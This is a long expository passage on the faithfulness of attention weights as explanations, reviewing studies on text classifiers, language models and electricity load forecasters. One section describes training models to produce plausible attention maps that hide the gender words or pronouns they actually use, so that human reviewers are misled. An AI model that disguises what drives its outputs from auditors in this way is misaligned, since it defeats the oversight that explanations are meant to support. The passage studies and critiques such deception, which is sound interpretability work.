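Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing but objected to their search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its weights with a component that learned alongside its other layers, so detaching the weights and choosing new ones gives a result that no trained model produces. They also thought the search had far too much freedom. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so there are 179 weights to adjust for a single output number, and Jain and Wallace adjusted them separately for every review. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one.

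They proposed four tests. The simplest replaces learned attention with uniform weights and retrains the model. This made almost no difference on two news datasets, so they dropped those datasets, reasoning that attention can't explain much in a task that doesn't need it. Next, they trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. It was surprisingly stable on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews. It varied widely for patients without diabetes, so the distant alternatives that Jain and Wallace found for those patients are less impressive.

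The third test transfers attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. The transferred weights stay frozen while the simpler model trains. For the fourth, they trained a complete adversarial model to imitate the original's predictions while moving its attention as far away as possible. Its loss for each text was

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

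where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the summed absolute difference between their output probabilities, KL measures the distance between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the distance counts. Unlike the earlier search, this forces one set of parameters to work for every text. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1, with 1 the best.

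| Model and source of its weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word model, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word model, its own attention | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word model, the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
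| Word-by-word model, an adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simpler model did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that attention captures something real about which words matter. The result rules out the idea that the weights are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they are faithful, because the test measures how useful they are to a second model. The LSTM processes the whole text before it assigns the weights, so they can carry useful information about the label even if the LSTM itself relies on something else. Similarly, the adversary's weights may fail because they were made to work with the adversary's own hidden states, which a word-by-word model doesn't have.

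The adversaries support Jain and Wallace more than the paper's title suggests. On IMDB, one adversary reached an average divergence of 0.615, near the maximum, and still had an F1 score of 0.905, slightly above the original's. So two trained models can be equally accurate with almost completely different heat maps. On the diabetes task, an adversary could reach a divergence of 0.409 without lowering its score, but at 0.646 its score fell to 0.690, below that of a model with uniform weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the earlier search made attention look considerably easier to manipulate than it is, but also that their results should worry anyone who hopes to find the one faithful account of a model in its attention weights.

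### Training a model to hide what it uses

An adversary that merely avoids the original weights often ends up with an odd-looking heat map. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to produce believable maps that leave out particular words. They chose a set $I$ of words and added a penalty to the training loss:

$$-\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i\Big)$$

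If the chosen words hold half of the attention, the penalty is $0.69\lambda$, and if they hold 1 per cent, it is $0.01\lambda$.

The cleanest test used Wikipedia biographies that Pruthi and colleagues had labelled as male or female only by their pronouns. An LSTM given the text without the pronouns classified 63.3 per cent correctly, so a model with a perfect score must be using them. After ordinary training, the model reached 100 per cent accuracy and placed 96.8 per cent of its attention on the pronouns. With the penalty, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent, but the pronouns received less than a millionth of one per cent of the attention.

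When the researchers set the remaining attention on the pronouns to zero after training, the LSTM still classified over 99 per cent of the biographies correctly, because its recurrent connections had already copied the pronouns' information into the states of neighbouring words. A model with no encoder cannot copy information this way, and the same change reduced its accuracy to about 50 per cent. It had instead made the pronouns' vectors much larger, so they still had an effect when multiplied by tiny attention weights.

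In another experiment, a model had to classify short biographies of doctors as physicians or surgeons, and the hidden words were those that reveal gender. Three graduate students looked at heat maps from an ordinary model and judged that gender had influenced 66 per cent of its predictions. For the model with the penalty they said 0 per cent, and they trusted its maps almost as much (2.67 against 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4). Three people are too few for a reliable percentage, but it is hardly surprising that they missed the influence of gender when the maps showed almost no attention on the words that reveal it.

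Hiding a model's use of relevant words sometimes made it perform worse. One small model lost its accuracy when it had to judge film reviews without attending to them. In English-to-German translation, cutting the attention on the matching source words from 20.6 to 1.1 per cent lowered BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, from 24.4 to 20.6.

Ordinary training contains no such penalty, so these results don't show that attention maps usually hide what a model uses. But the possibility matters in an audit. A regulator might want to know whether a utility's forecaster relied on household income. If the utility had trained the model itself, a blank cell for income in the attention map wouldn't prove that the model ignored income.

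### Why not use attribution methods?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, questioned why researchers were still defending attention as an explanation. Most of the papers in the dispute were about which input words mattered most for a prediction, and were implicitly written for a developer who needs a faithful answer. Attribution methods are designed to provide that answer. They follow the computation from input to output, whereas attention weights describe one point along the way, where the states may already mix several words. Bastings and Filippova also found it ironic that researchers check attention against gradients when they could use the gradients directly.

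One of the methods they recommend considering is integrated gradients. It averages the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline $b$ to the actual input $x$, in $m$ steps, and multiplies the result by the distance travelled:

$$(x_i - b_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - b)\Big)$$

The average gradient helps where a model's response has levelled off, so that the gradient at the input itself is close to zero. For a linear forecaster with average load as the baseline, the formula reduces to the coefficient times the reading minus its average, or coefficient × (reading − average), which equals the Shapley value that is true to the model.

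Convenience is a weak reason to use attention weights to explain forecasts, since computing gradients takes one line of code and one backward pass. Deleting each input in turn takes one run per input plus one with all inputs intact, or 97 runs for the utility's window, which is not much computation for a single forecast from a small model.

Jain and Wallace's argument has a gap because attribution methods disagree with each other. Neely (2021), in *Order in the Court*, compared five of them on two kinds of model and found low agreement overall, especially for the Transformer. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) gives an example in which the average $\tau$ between all the methods was 0.01, and argues that nobody should reject attention for failing to match methods that don't match one another. This disagreement weakens Jain and Wallace's first test if someone repeats it on a Transformer. It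 weakens their original result less, because the two comparison measures mostly agreed in their LSTMs.

Bastings and Filippova acknowledge the usual limits of deletion tests and of explanations that give each input a single score. They consider the role of attention inside a model a good research topic, but they object to using attention to rank inputs. A method defined in terms of the model's output is better justified for that purpose, even if there are several competing methods of this kind.

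### Similar hidden states

Mohankumar and colleagues looked for the reason that shuffling attention changes so little. They measured how closely the hidden states of an LSTM point in the same direction, using a quantity called conicity:

$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \cos\big(h_t, \bar{h}\big)$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average state. A value of 1 means that all the states point the same way. On 14 tasks it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, while vectors with random directions scored between 0.02 and 0.30. Any weighted average of such similar vectors comes out much the same, so the weights have little to act on.

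Even when states point in similar directions, changing the weights on them can change the prediction. Suppose two states are (10, 1) and (10, 2). With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 their sum is (10, 1.1), and with the weights swapped it is (10, 1.9). The two sums point in almost the same direction, but if the final layer uses only the second number, its input rises by 73 per cent. The effect on predictions therefore has to be tested as well. Mohankumar and colleagues did so and found that shuffling the weights changed the ordinary LSTM's output very little on several datasets.

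One remedy subtracts from each new state the part that points along the average of the earlier states. Another, the Diversity LSTM, adds conicity to the training loss so that the model learns to keep its states apart. It cut conicity by 71 to 93 per cent, with relative changes in accuracy ranging from $-7.7$ to $+6.7$ per cent. Shuffling the attention weights then changed the output considerably, and removing words in order of attention changed the label much sooner. The average correlation between attention weights and gradients rose from 0.43 to 0.77 on Amazon reviews, but fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on one task, judging whether a sentence follows from another.

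The Diversity LSTM's attention maps also looked more sensible. Punctuation made up 11 per cent of the text in Yelp reviews but received 28.6 per cent of the ordinary LSTM's attention, compared with 3.1 per cent of the Diversity LSTM's. People who compared pairs of heat maps preferred the Diversity LSTM's for 72 per cent of the Yelp reviews. These preferences measure plausibility. The evidence for better faithfulness comes from the shuffling and removal tests and applies to the retrained model, so a utility that wanted to explain its existing forecaster would have to replace it with a different one.

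The finding is a reason for caution about attention maps from forecasters with an LSTM before attention, because neighbouring hours have similar loads and the LSTM's memory would tend to make their states more similar still. Conicity measures this similarity and takes little compute. If it is high, a sharp peak in the attention map may have very little effect on the forecast.

### Does a highlighted input help or hurt?

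Every softmax weight is positive, so an attention map can't distinguish a word that supports the prediction from one that opposes it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this matters. They take the input $x^*$ with the largest score, remove it, and compute the change in the model's confidence in its original answer:

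$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

If an input has a positive score but removing it raises the classifier's confidence, the explanation has the direction wrong and counts as a violation. The result can depend on how the input is removed, so Liu and colleagues averaged over three removal methods.

| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
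| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

In roughly 30 to 40 per cent of cases, the input with the most attention counted against the model's prediction. For one Yelp review, the model predicted a negative rating, but the attention map highlighted "good service" in the same way as "horrible garbage".

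How serious this is depends on how the reader interprets the map. Someone who takes a bright cell to mean "this input mattered" may still be right when the input counted against the answer. Attention did reasonably well in some of the same models on measures that ignore direction. The last row of the table suggests that the missing sign is only part of the problem. Multiplying attention by the size of the gradient also gives scores that are never negative, yet it cuts violations on AG News from 0.28 to 0.07. It can do so only by choosing a different top input, one more likely to support the answer.

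Liu and colleagues included two Transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, which answer questions about images. Most explanation methods had more violations on these than on the simpler models. In a separate experiment with the simpler models, violations also tended to increase with the number of layers. For load forecasts, the equivalent error would be to take a bright cell on Sunday's evening peak as the reason for a high forecast when that load reading had lowered the forecast.

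### Which claims survive, and for which models

The experiments don't fully support the slogan "attention is not explanation." A few clear failures are enough to refute the assumption that a high weight always marks an influential input, and Pruthi and colleagues provided them in experiments where they knew which words the model needed. But attention didn't fail everywhere, as it would have to if it never explained anything. It did well in models without an encoder, where each weight applies to a single word, and it was hard to alter without consequences when a few words settled the diagnosis of diabetes. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) likewise concludes that the debate neither proved nor disproved that attention is interpretable.

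The choice of task may also have made attention look worse than it is. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, tried to explain both the favourable and the unfavourable findings by comparing tasks. As Bastings and Filippova summarise their argument, attention matters much less when a model reads a single text than when it relates two, as in translation. Uniform weights substantially harm translation, while random weights barely affect text classification. A forecaster that has to find the right past hour for each future hour may be closer to translation. Training it with uniform attention would show whether it needs its learned weights, which is worth checking before interpreting them.

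The LSTM results are a reason for caution about Transformers, but they can't be used to estimate an error rate for them. Transformers also mix information between positions, but through attention rather than a recurrent memory. Two of the experiments tested Transformers directly. One used VisualBERT and LXMERT. In the other, Pruthi and colleagues applied their penalty to BERT, which had to classify film reviews that each came with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia. Without the review, BERT's accuracy was 50.4 per cent. The penalty reduced the largest share of attention that any head gave to the review from 96.2 to less than 0.001 per cent, but accuracy only fell from 90.8 to 90.2 per cent.

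Newer evidence comes from much larger models trained in the ordinary way. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, studied four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each position they calculated what fraction of the attention layer's output it supplies:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\|\tilde{v}_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\,\cos(o_i, \tilde{v}_j)$$

Here $\tilde{v}_j$ is the value vector after the output projection and $o_i$ is the layer's output at position $i$. The cosine accounts for direction, which the vector lengths used by Kobayashi and colleagues leave out, so a position whose vector points against the output gets a negative score. The scores add up to 1.

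They then erased positions in the order of each ranking and measured how much worse the models became at predicting text. Raw attention was the worst of the four rankings on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Multiplying attention by the length of the value vector improved the results, and adding the direction improved them most. However, the erasure sets value vectors to zero, which favours a score built from those vectors. Raw attention also did worst, and the score with direction best, when they tested the accuracy of one of the models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, on question-answering and other language tasks, but this test erased positions in the same way and so has the same bias.

 

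How closely attention weights matched contributions to the output depended heavily on whether the first position in the text was included. Language models often give that position a large share of attention, though it contributes little to the output. Over all positions in LLaMA-3.1-8B, attention weights alone accounted for 5.5 per cent of the variance in contributions. Without the first position, they accounted for 44.9 per cent, and weights and direction together accounted for 83.4 per cent. Like Kobayashi and colleagues' lengths, these percentages describe only a single layer. In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones. A forecaster whose positions all attend to the whole window may not develop the same pattern, so the percentages can't be applied to it without measuring its own value vectors.

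## Interventions on trained forecasters

Attention mattered little in some text classifiers, and researchers can test directly whether the same is true of forecasters. They can train a model without attention, alter the attention weights of a trained model, or erase the inputs with the highest weights. These tests can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

### Training without attention

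Liang, Zhu and Sun (2025), in *Why Attention Fails*, studied several Transformer forecasters, chiefly PatchTST, which cuts each series into patches and treats every patch as a position. They trained the models with four substitutes for the attention matrix:

- A matrix of zeros removes the attention layer's output, so each patch goes only through the residual path and the feed-forward layers.
- An identity matrix lets each patch attend only to itself. The layer keeps its value and output projections, but no information moves between patches.
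- An average matrix gives each of the $T$ patches a weight of $1/T$, whatever it contains.
- A fixed matrix holds ordinary trainable parameters, the same for every window.

In their opening example, PatchTST has a mean squared error of 0.277 both with and without attention. The table gives some of their other results. ETTh1 is a dataset of hourly readings from an electricity transformer, and Timer is a large pre-trained forecaster.

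| Model and data | Own attention | Average | Identity | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST, ETTh1, 96 steps | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.384 |
| PatchTST, Weather, 96 steps | 0.162 | 0.154 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| Timer, Electricity | 0.133 | 0.135 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| Timer, Traffic | 0.350 | 0.358 | 0.397 | 0.394 |

Across five datasets and four horizons, removing attention lowered PatchTST's error in 19 of the 20 cases and left it unchanged in the other. On Electricity and Traffic, which each contain hundreds of series, PatchTST and iTransformer, a model that treats each whole series as one position, became slightly less accurate without attention. Timer's error rose more, by 16 per cent on Electricity and 13 per cent on Traffic, but replacing its learned weights with uniform ones raised its error by only about 2 per cent. So combining patches helps on these data, but the choice of weights,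 which a heat map displays, adds little to average accuracy.

PatchTST has a second way to combine patches besides attention. Its final linear layer takes the vectors of all patches as input, with separate coefficients for each position in the window, so a version without attention still uses the whole window. Liang and colleagues also lengthened the patches until a single one covered the entire input, which left attention nothing to combine, and the error hardly changed.

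Liang and colleagues overstate the evidence when they describe their results as consistent across models. Their detailed tables for iTransformer repeat the PatchTST tables digit for digit at all four horizons. Two different models would not produce identical results, so those tables can't count as separate support. For Lag-Llama, another pre-trained forecaster, the interventions raised error in some cases and lowered it in others. Its error on exchange rates (measured with a score for probabilistic forecasts) rose from 0.015 to 0.059 with zero attention and to 0.115 with the identity matrix. On airline passenger numbers, uniform weights cut its error from 0.118 to 0.069.

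*Self-Gating Attention for Efficient Time Series Forecasting* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides separate support for the finding about fixed weights. It compared the attention maps of TimeXer, another Transformer forecaster, for four windows of electrical transformer readings, some with quite different shapes. Within each head, the maps had an average cosine similarity between 0.885 and 0.975, where 1 means identical proportions. Lists of positive numbers tend to score high on this measure anyway, so the paper also compared real maps with shuffled ones, using 100 windows from each of three datasets. The real maps were more alike by 0.08 to 0.18. Replacing the computed weights with a single learned matrix per head raised the error from 0.315 to 0.318.

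Wang and colleagues are promoting a substitute for attention that needs less computation, and they find some variation between windows that they think is worth keeping. But an attention map that barely changes from window to window can't explain much of why a model forecasts a higher load for one Monday than for another. Most of that difference must come from the value vectors and the other paths through the network.

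### Disturbing a model after training

A model retrained without attention can learn to make up for its absence, just as it can for a missing input, so retraining tests only whether the task needs attention. Interpreting an existing attention map requires intervening on the model that produced it.

Liang and colleagues did this as well. They took a trained model, added random noise $\epsilon$ to its attention scores, and blended the resulting weights with a uniform average:

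$$A = (1-\alpha)\,\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + \epsilon\right) + \frac{\alpha}{T}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ every patch gets the same weight. The model's error hardly moved at any setting. The same kind of disturbance in the feed-forward layers, with noise before the nonlinearity and smoothing afterwards, raised the error sharply. I would put less weight on that contrast, 

because an average of real value vectors is still a fairly ordinary input for the next layer, while noisy feed-forward activations may not be.

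A comparison with an image classifier is more useful because it shows that this kind of test does detect attention that a model depends on. When Liang and colleagues made attention uniform throughout a trained Vision Transformer, its accuracy on a ten-class task fell from 89.8 to 33.4 per cent. Uniform attention in the last four of its eight blocks caused most of the drop. Deleting the codes for each patch's position similarly reduced the image classifier's accuracy to 32.4 per cent but left PatchTST's error at 0.142.

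If uniform weights work as well as the computed ones, either the computed weights were already close to uniform or the differences between them had little effect. A heat map can make nearly uniform weights look very different, because plotting software usually stretches the colour scale to fit the data. With 21 patches, uniform attention gives each patch about 4.8 per cent, and a map of weights from 4 to 6 per cent can show as much contrast as a map of weights from 0 to 90 per cent.

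Average error can also hide changes in individual forecasts. Suppose the actual load is 1,000 megawatts and the forecast is 980 before the weights are perturbed and 1,020 after. The absolute error is the same, but the forecast has moved by 40 megawatts, and an explanation of the forecast should account for that. The perturbation results include only the average error, so they are strong evidence that the exact weights aren't needed for accuracy, but weaker evidence that the weights don't influence individual forecasts.

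### A series with a hidden rule

We rarely know which patches of a real series matter, so Liang and colleagues built a series for which we do. It combines a sine wave, a little noise, and a triangular bump that lasts 10 steps and recurs every 80 steps. The height of each bump depends on the current state of a small state machine, whose next state depends only on the current one. Some transitions are random and others are certain. PatchTST received 336 steps in 21 patches, four or five of which contained a bump. To predict the next bump, it needed to find the latest one and apply the transition rule.

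To make the attention map readable, the experiment used a model with a single attention head and extra positions that stood for the future patches. The attention weights had nearly the same distribution on patches with bumps as on patches without them. In one window, the patch with the most recent bump got almost no attention. The model also hadn't learned the rule. When the next state was 3, it often predicted a height close to 1 or stayed around 1.75.

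The flat map is consistent with the bad predictions here, so it isn't misleading. But we know from the predictions that the forecaster failed. The flat map alone wouldn't have shown this, because the bracket models of Wen and colleagues exceeded 99 per cent accuracy with completely uniform attention. The experiment also included no forecaster that learned the rule, so we can't tell whether a successful model would have had bright cells at the bumps.

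Liang and colleagues blame the linear step that turns each patch into a vector, which they think gives attention too little structure to use. Their own follow-up makes the cause less clear, because replacing that step with a small nonlinear network did not give attention a larger role. With the network in place, PatchTST's error on weather data was 0.154 with its own attention and 0.155 with uniform attention.

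### Attention and the hour of the peak

Grid operators care about when demand will peak as well as how high it will go. In *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak*, Akamatsu and Yamanaka (2026) asked whether attention could show where a load forecaster places the peak. Their model turns the past 168 hours of demand in Panama into an image, which a Vision Transformer summarises as a vector. That vector is the query for an attention layer over the 24 hours to be forecast, each represented by 12 weather values and three calendar variables. Averaged over heads, the attention map has one weight per forecast hour, so a reader might interpret the hour with the largest weight as the expected peak.

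On the 31 days of January 2019, the forecast's peak had a median timing error of 0 hours and fell in the right hour on 51.6 per cent of days. The hour with the most attention had a median error of 5 hours and was never the right hour. The forecast's peak was closer to the real peak on 27 days, the hour with the most attention was closer on two, and they tied on two.

A maximum can be unstable when a profile is nearly flat, so Akamatsu and Yamanaka also measured how much attention fell within an hour of the peak, relative to uniform attention:

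$$\text{lift} = \frac{\text{attention within one hour of the peak}}{3/24}$$

The lift was 1.16 around the observed peak, so those three hours received 14.5 per cent of the attention instead of 12.5. It was 1.11 around the predicted peak.

The daily profiles were far from random, though. Their correlation with the mean profile averaged 0.83. When the researchers replaced all future weather with its training average, the profile became almost uniform and the lift fell to 1.00. They take this as evidence that attention responds to the weather rather than just following a fixed pattern over the hours.

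That is right, but the flattening follows almost entirely from how softmax works. Calendar variables such as holidays normally stay the same all day, so once the weather is constant too, the 24 positions have nearly identical contents. Softmax then gives them nearly equal weights unless something else distinguishes the hours. The probe also measured only the change in attention, so it shows that weather affects the attention weights but not whether those weights affect the forecast.

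Peak timing is a fair test of how people might read this map. Someone who sees a bright cell at 14:00 tomorrow may well conclude that the model predicts the peak then, and for this model that would usually be wrong. It is a less fair test of faithfulness, because the layer was never built to show when the peak will occur. The layer uses one query for all 24 predictions, so there is no separate weight for the forecast at 18:00. The positions hold weather, not demand, and a hot afternoon can matter most for the load several hours later. The model may also get the timing from past demand, since repeating last week's load matched its median error and its share of exact hits. Akamatsu and Yamanaka make most of these points themselves and limit their conclusion to the reading they tested.

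A fairer test would change the weather in one future hour at a time and compare the change in the forecast with that hour's attention weight. If the weights explain the forecast, changing the weather in hours with high weights should move it more.

The researchers repeated the study with three random starting points and compared the runs on the same 30 days. The forecast's median timing error was 0 hours in every run, while the attention maximum's was 4.5, 6.0 and 1.0 hours. The lift around the observed peak ranged from 1.12 to 1.56. In every run, the forecast's peak was closer to the observed peak than the attention maximum was on most days. But someone who had trained only the third model would have had a map whose brightest hour was typically within an hour of the observed peak, and might have published it as an explanation of the forecast.

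They also tested a more modest use for the map, flagging a forecast as less reliable when attention and the forecast pointed to different hours. This didn't work, because that disagreement had a correlation of only 0.08 with the forecast's timing error.

### Scoring explanations at a matched budget

The ERASER scores of DeYoung and colleagues need some adaptation before they work for forecasters. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, adapted them to compare several models that come with built-in explanations. One of the models is their own, IB-Forecast, which has a mask that leaves only some blocks of the input open. For each window they count the values in the open blocks and call this number $k$. Every other explanation then has to name its own top $k$ values. If $r$ is that selection and $d$ the size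 of the change between two forecasts, the score is

$$\frac{d\big(f(x), f(x \setminus r)\big) - d\big(f(x), f(r)\big)}{d\big(f(x), f(\varnothing)\big)}$$

where $f(\varnothing)$ is the forecast with every input replaced. The first term is comprehensiveness and the second sufficiency, both as multiples of the change from erasing everything. A perfect selection scores 1, because deleting it does as much as deleting everything and keeping it alone changes nothing.

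| Explanation | Model it explains | ETTh1: compr. | ETTh1: suff. | ETTh1: score | ETTm1: score | Weather: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in mask | IB-Forecast | 1.019 | 0.069 | 0.950 | 0.923 | 0.848 |
| Erasing each block in turn | IB-Forecast | 0.991 | 0.171 | 0.820 | 0.637 | 0.703 |
| Random ranking | IB-Forecast | 0.261 | 0.943 | −0.682 | −0.547 | −0.591 |
| Exact linear contributions | DLinear | 0.588 | 0.201 | 0.387 | 0.521 | 0.838 |
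| Attention × variable selection | Temporal Fusion Transformer | 0.798 | 2.276 | −1.478 | −0.347 | 0.420 |

For the Temporal Fusion Transformer on ETTh1, the budget averages 13.9 per cent of the input. Deleting the values with the highest weights moves the forecast 0.798 times as far as deleting everything, so those values matter. But keeping only those values moves it 2.276 times as far as deleting everything. The score is $0.798 - 2.276 = -1.478$.

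Even in a linear model, keeping only some inputs can move the forecast further from its original value than erasing all of them, if the inputs' contributions oppose each other. Suppose the forecast would be 100 megawatts with every input at its average, the selected hours lower it by 13, and the rest raise it by 23. The full forecast is 110. Erasing everything moves it by 10, to 100, while keeping only the selected hours moves it by 23, to 87, so sufficiency is 2.3. A nonlinear network can also respond strangely to a window that is mostly filler.

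DLinear's contributions are exact, yet they score only 0.387 on ETTh1. Suppose each of 100 inputs raises a linear forecast by 0.1 megawatts. Any 14 of them account for 14 per cent of the total. Deleting them gives a comprehensiveness of 0.14, keeping only them gives a sufficiency of 0.86, and the score is −0.72, even though the explanation is correct. If the forecast depended on only 14 inputs, the same method would score 1. The score therefore depends both on whether the explanation is right and on whether the model's influence is concentrated enough to fit the budget. Zheng and colleagues attribute DLinear's varying scores to influence spread across the window.

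The same caution applies to the Temporal Fusion Transformer, whose low scores could come from bad weights, spread-out influence or both. A random ranking of its own inputs would help to separate these causes, but the random ranking in the table is for IB-Forecast, so we can't tell whether −1.478 is worse than chance for this model.

### What to put in place of a deleted reading

Another reason scores from different models are hard to compare is that the filler for deleted values varies by model. Zheng and colleagues replace a deleted value with whatever counts as "nothing unusual" for the model. This is a learned daily profile, adjusted to the window's level and spread, for IB-Forecast, and the window's mean for models without such a profile.

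The choice of filler can greatly change how important a reading appears. Suppose the utility's load averages 1,000 megawatts over the window, usually reaches 1,200 at 18:00, and was 1,210 at 18:00 on Sunday. Replacing Sunday's reading with the profile value of 1,200 changes it by 10 megawatts, while replacing it with the mean of 1,000 changes it by 210. In a linear forecaster, the reading would therefore appear 21 times as important with the mean. Neither choice is wrong, because the profile tests the influence of what was unusual about Sunday evening, while the mean also tests the influence of the ordinary evening peak.

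Zheng and colleagues also hold the window's mean and spread at their original values during erasure. Otherwise, deleting one block would rescale all the others, and the test would no longer isolate the deleted block. This is reasonable, but it excludes one real way a reading affects the forecast, which is by changing the mean and spread.

Each model in the table is tested with its own filler and its own denominator, on a budget set by IB-Forecast's mask. Comparisons between explanations of the same model, such as the mask and block-by-block erasure, are more reliable. Even these favor the mask, because the model was trained with it and the filler matches what a closed block means.

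Zheng and colleagues, who propose a rival to the Temporal Fusion Transformer, tested their own reimplementation of it, without static inputs, known future inputs or quantile forecasts. They added a normalisation step and tuned it on validation data, as they did their own model. To get one number per reading, they multiplied the attention weight by the variable-selection weight. Lim and colleagues plotted those two quantities separately and never presented the product as a measure of importance. The negative scores are therefore a good reason to distrust the product as a ranking, but weaker evidence about the two original plots.

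A second test uses synthetic data and does not involve erasure. Zheng and colleagues planted short events that determined future values and checked whether each explanation ranked those time steps above the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the Temporal Fusion Transformer's product scored between 0.49 and 0.55 on three kinds of event, and IB-Forecast's mask scored between 0.69 and 0.91. The researchers designed the data to match IB-Forecast's assumptions, so its higher scores are unsurprising, but the other model's near-chance scores are harder to attribute to the choice of filler.

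### A mask that limits what the forecast can use

IB-Forecast takes a different approach from models that print soft weights. It first subtracts the window's mean $\mu$ from each variable, divides by the window's spread $\sigma$ and subtracts the learned profile $Q$. What remains, $D$, is the part of the window that departs from routine. A small Transformer examines $D$ in blocks of 12 time steps and decides for each block whether its gate $m$ is open (1) or closed (0). The forecast is then

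$$\hat{Y} = \sigma \big( g(m \odot D) + Q_{\text{future}} \big) + \mu$$

where $g$ is a linear map or a small network, and $\odot$ multiplies each block by its gate. A closed block enters $g$ as zeros. As long as the gates, $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $Q$ stay the same, nothing in that block can change the forecast. No attention map offers such a guarantee, since even a tiny weight can multiply a large vector and a residual path can bypass the weights.

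In one of the paper's ablations, the researchers replaced the hard cut with gates that could take values between 0 and 1, as attention and variable-selection weights do. Part of every block then passed through the gates, so the top blocks alone no longer reproduced the forecast, and the score on ETTh1 fell from 0.96 to 0.62. The forecasts were slightly more accurate, with an error of 0.378 instead of 0.388.

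The guarantee is limited because closed blocks still affect the forecast in two ways. First, the model computes the mean and spread from the whole window. If load is 80 megawatts higher throughout a closed block of 12 hours, the mean of the 96-hour window rises by 10 megawatts, and the model adds that mean to every predicted hour. Second, the gate network takes every block as input before it closes any, so a closed block can affect which others are open. This is probably why the mask's sufficiency on ETTh1 is 0.069 and not zero, since replacing the closed blocks can change the forecast only through the gates when the mean and spread are held fixed.

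On a normal Monday, most gates may be closed, with the forecast coming almost entirely from the level, the spread and the daily profile, so the mask explains little more than that the day is as usual. Zheng and colleagues disclose the profile, and an engineer can plot it as a typical daily curve, but the mask doesn't show which readings set today's level or why the profile has its shape. These parts of the model matter, since removing the profile raised the error on ETTh1 by 10 per cent. For the open blocks, the mask shows which ones $g$ could use, but not how much each one mattered or whether it raised or lowered the forecast.

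When Zheng and colleagues removed the penalty that keeps the mask within its budget, every gate opened and the score rose to a perfect 1.0, because keeping the entire input reproduces the forecast. They call this result vacuous. Reports of such scores should include the size of the mask.

The restriction reduces accuracy only slightly on some data. On the three datasets in the table, the error at budgets of 13 to 20 per cent was at most 3.5 per cent above that of a version that uses the full input. On Traffic, which has 862 series, IB-Forecast's error was 9 per cent higher than that of a leading black-box model.

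### Erasing variables by attention weight

The most favourable result for attention comes from *CVTA* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, 2026), which forecasts irregular measurements such as those from intensive care. For each variable, the model keeps the latest value, the time since that measurement and the recent slope. Two attention layers combine this information across variables, one for the values and one for the slopes. Joshi and Hauskrecht followed Serrano and Smith in setting the weights of the three most attended variables to zero, rescaling the others to add up to 1, and measuring the error again.

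On data from intensive-care patients, the mean squared error rose by 0.0417 from its normal value of 0.00226, making it about 19 times as large. Removing the three least attended variables lowered the error by about 0.00001. Joshi and Hauskrecht conclude that the weights are faithful.

Half of this contrast, the small effect of removing the bottom three variables, was almost guaranteed. As in Serrano and Smith's test, removing variables with a total weight of $a$ changes the layer's output by $a/(1-a)$ times the gap between that output and the removed variables' attention-weighted average value vector. When $a$ is close to zero, so is the change, unless the removed value vectors are very large. In one of the paper's examples, a patient with high lactate, the top three weights are 0.22, 0.17 and 0.11, or about 0.50 in total, which gives a factor of about 0.98. The top eight variables hold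 0.77 of the attention, leaving 0.23 for the other 29. The bottom three can therefore hold at most 0.024, which gives a factor of at most 0.025. The factor is thus at least about 40 times larger for the top three, whether or not those variables matter more to the prediction.

A proper control would remove the same total weight from other variables. In the lactate example, the 34 variables below the top three hold almost exactly half of the attention, so the researchers could remove all 34 and keep the top three. If the error rose as much as it did without the top three, the original result would show that removing half of the attention raises the error, whichever variables hold it. If the error barely rose, that would be evidence for the ranking. Where the top three hold less of the attention, the control could use random sets of other variables with the same total weight.

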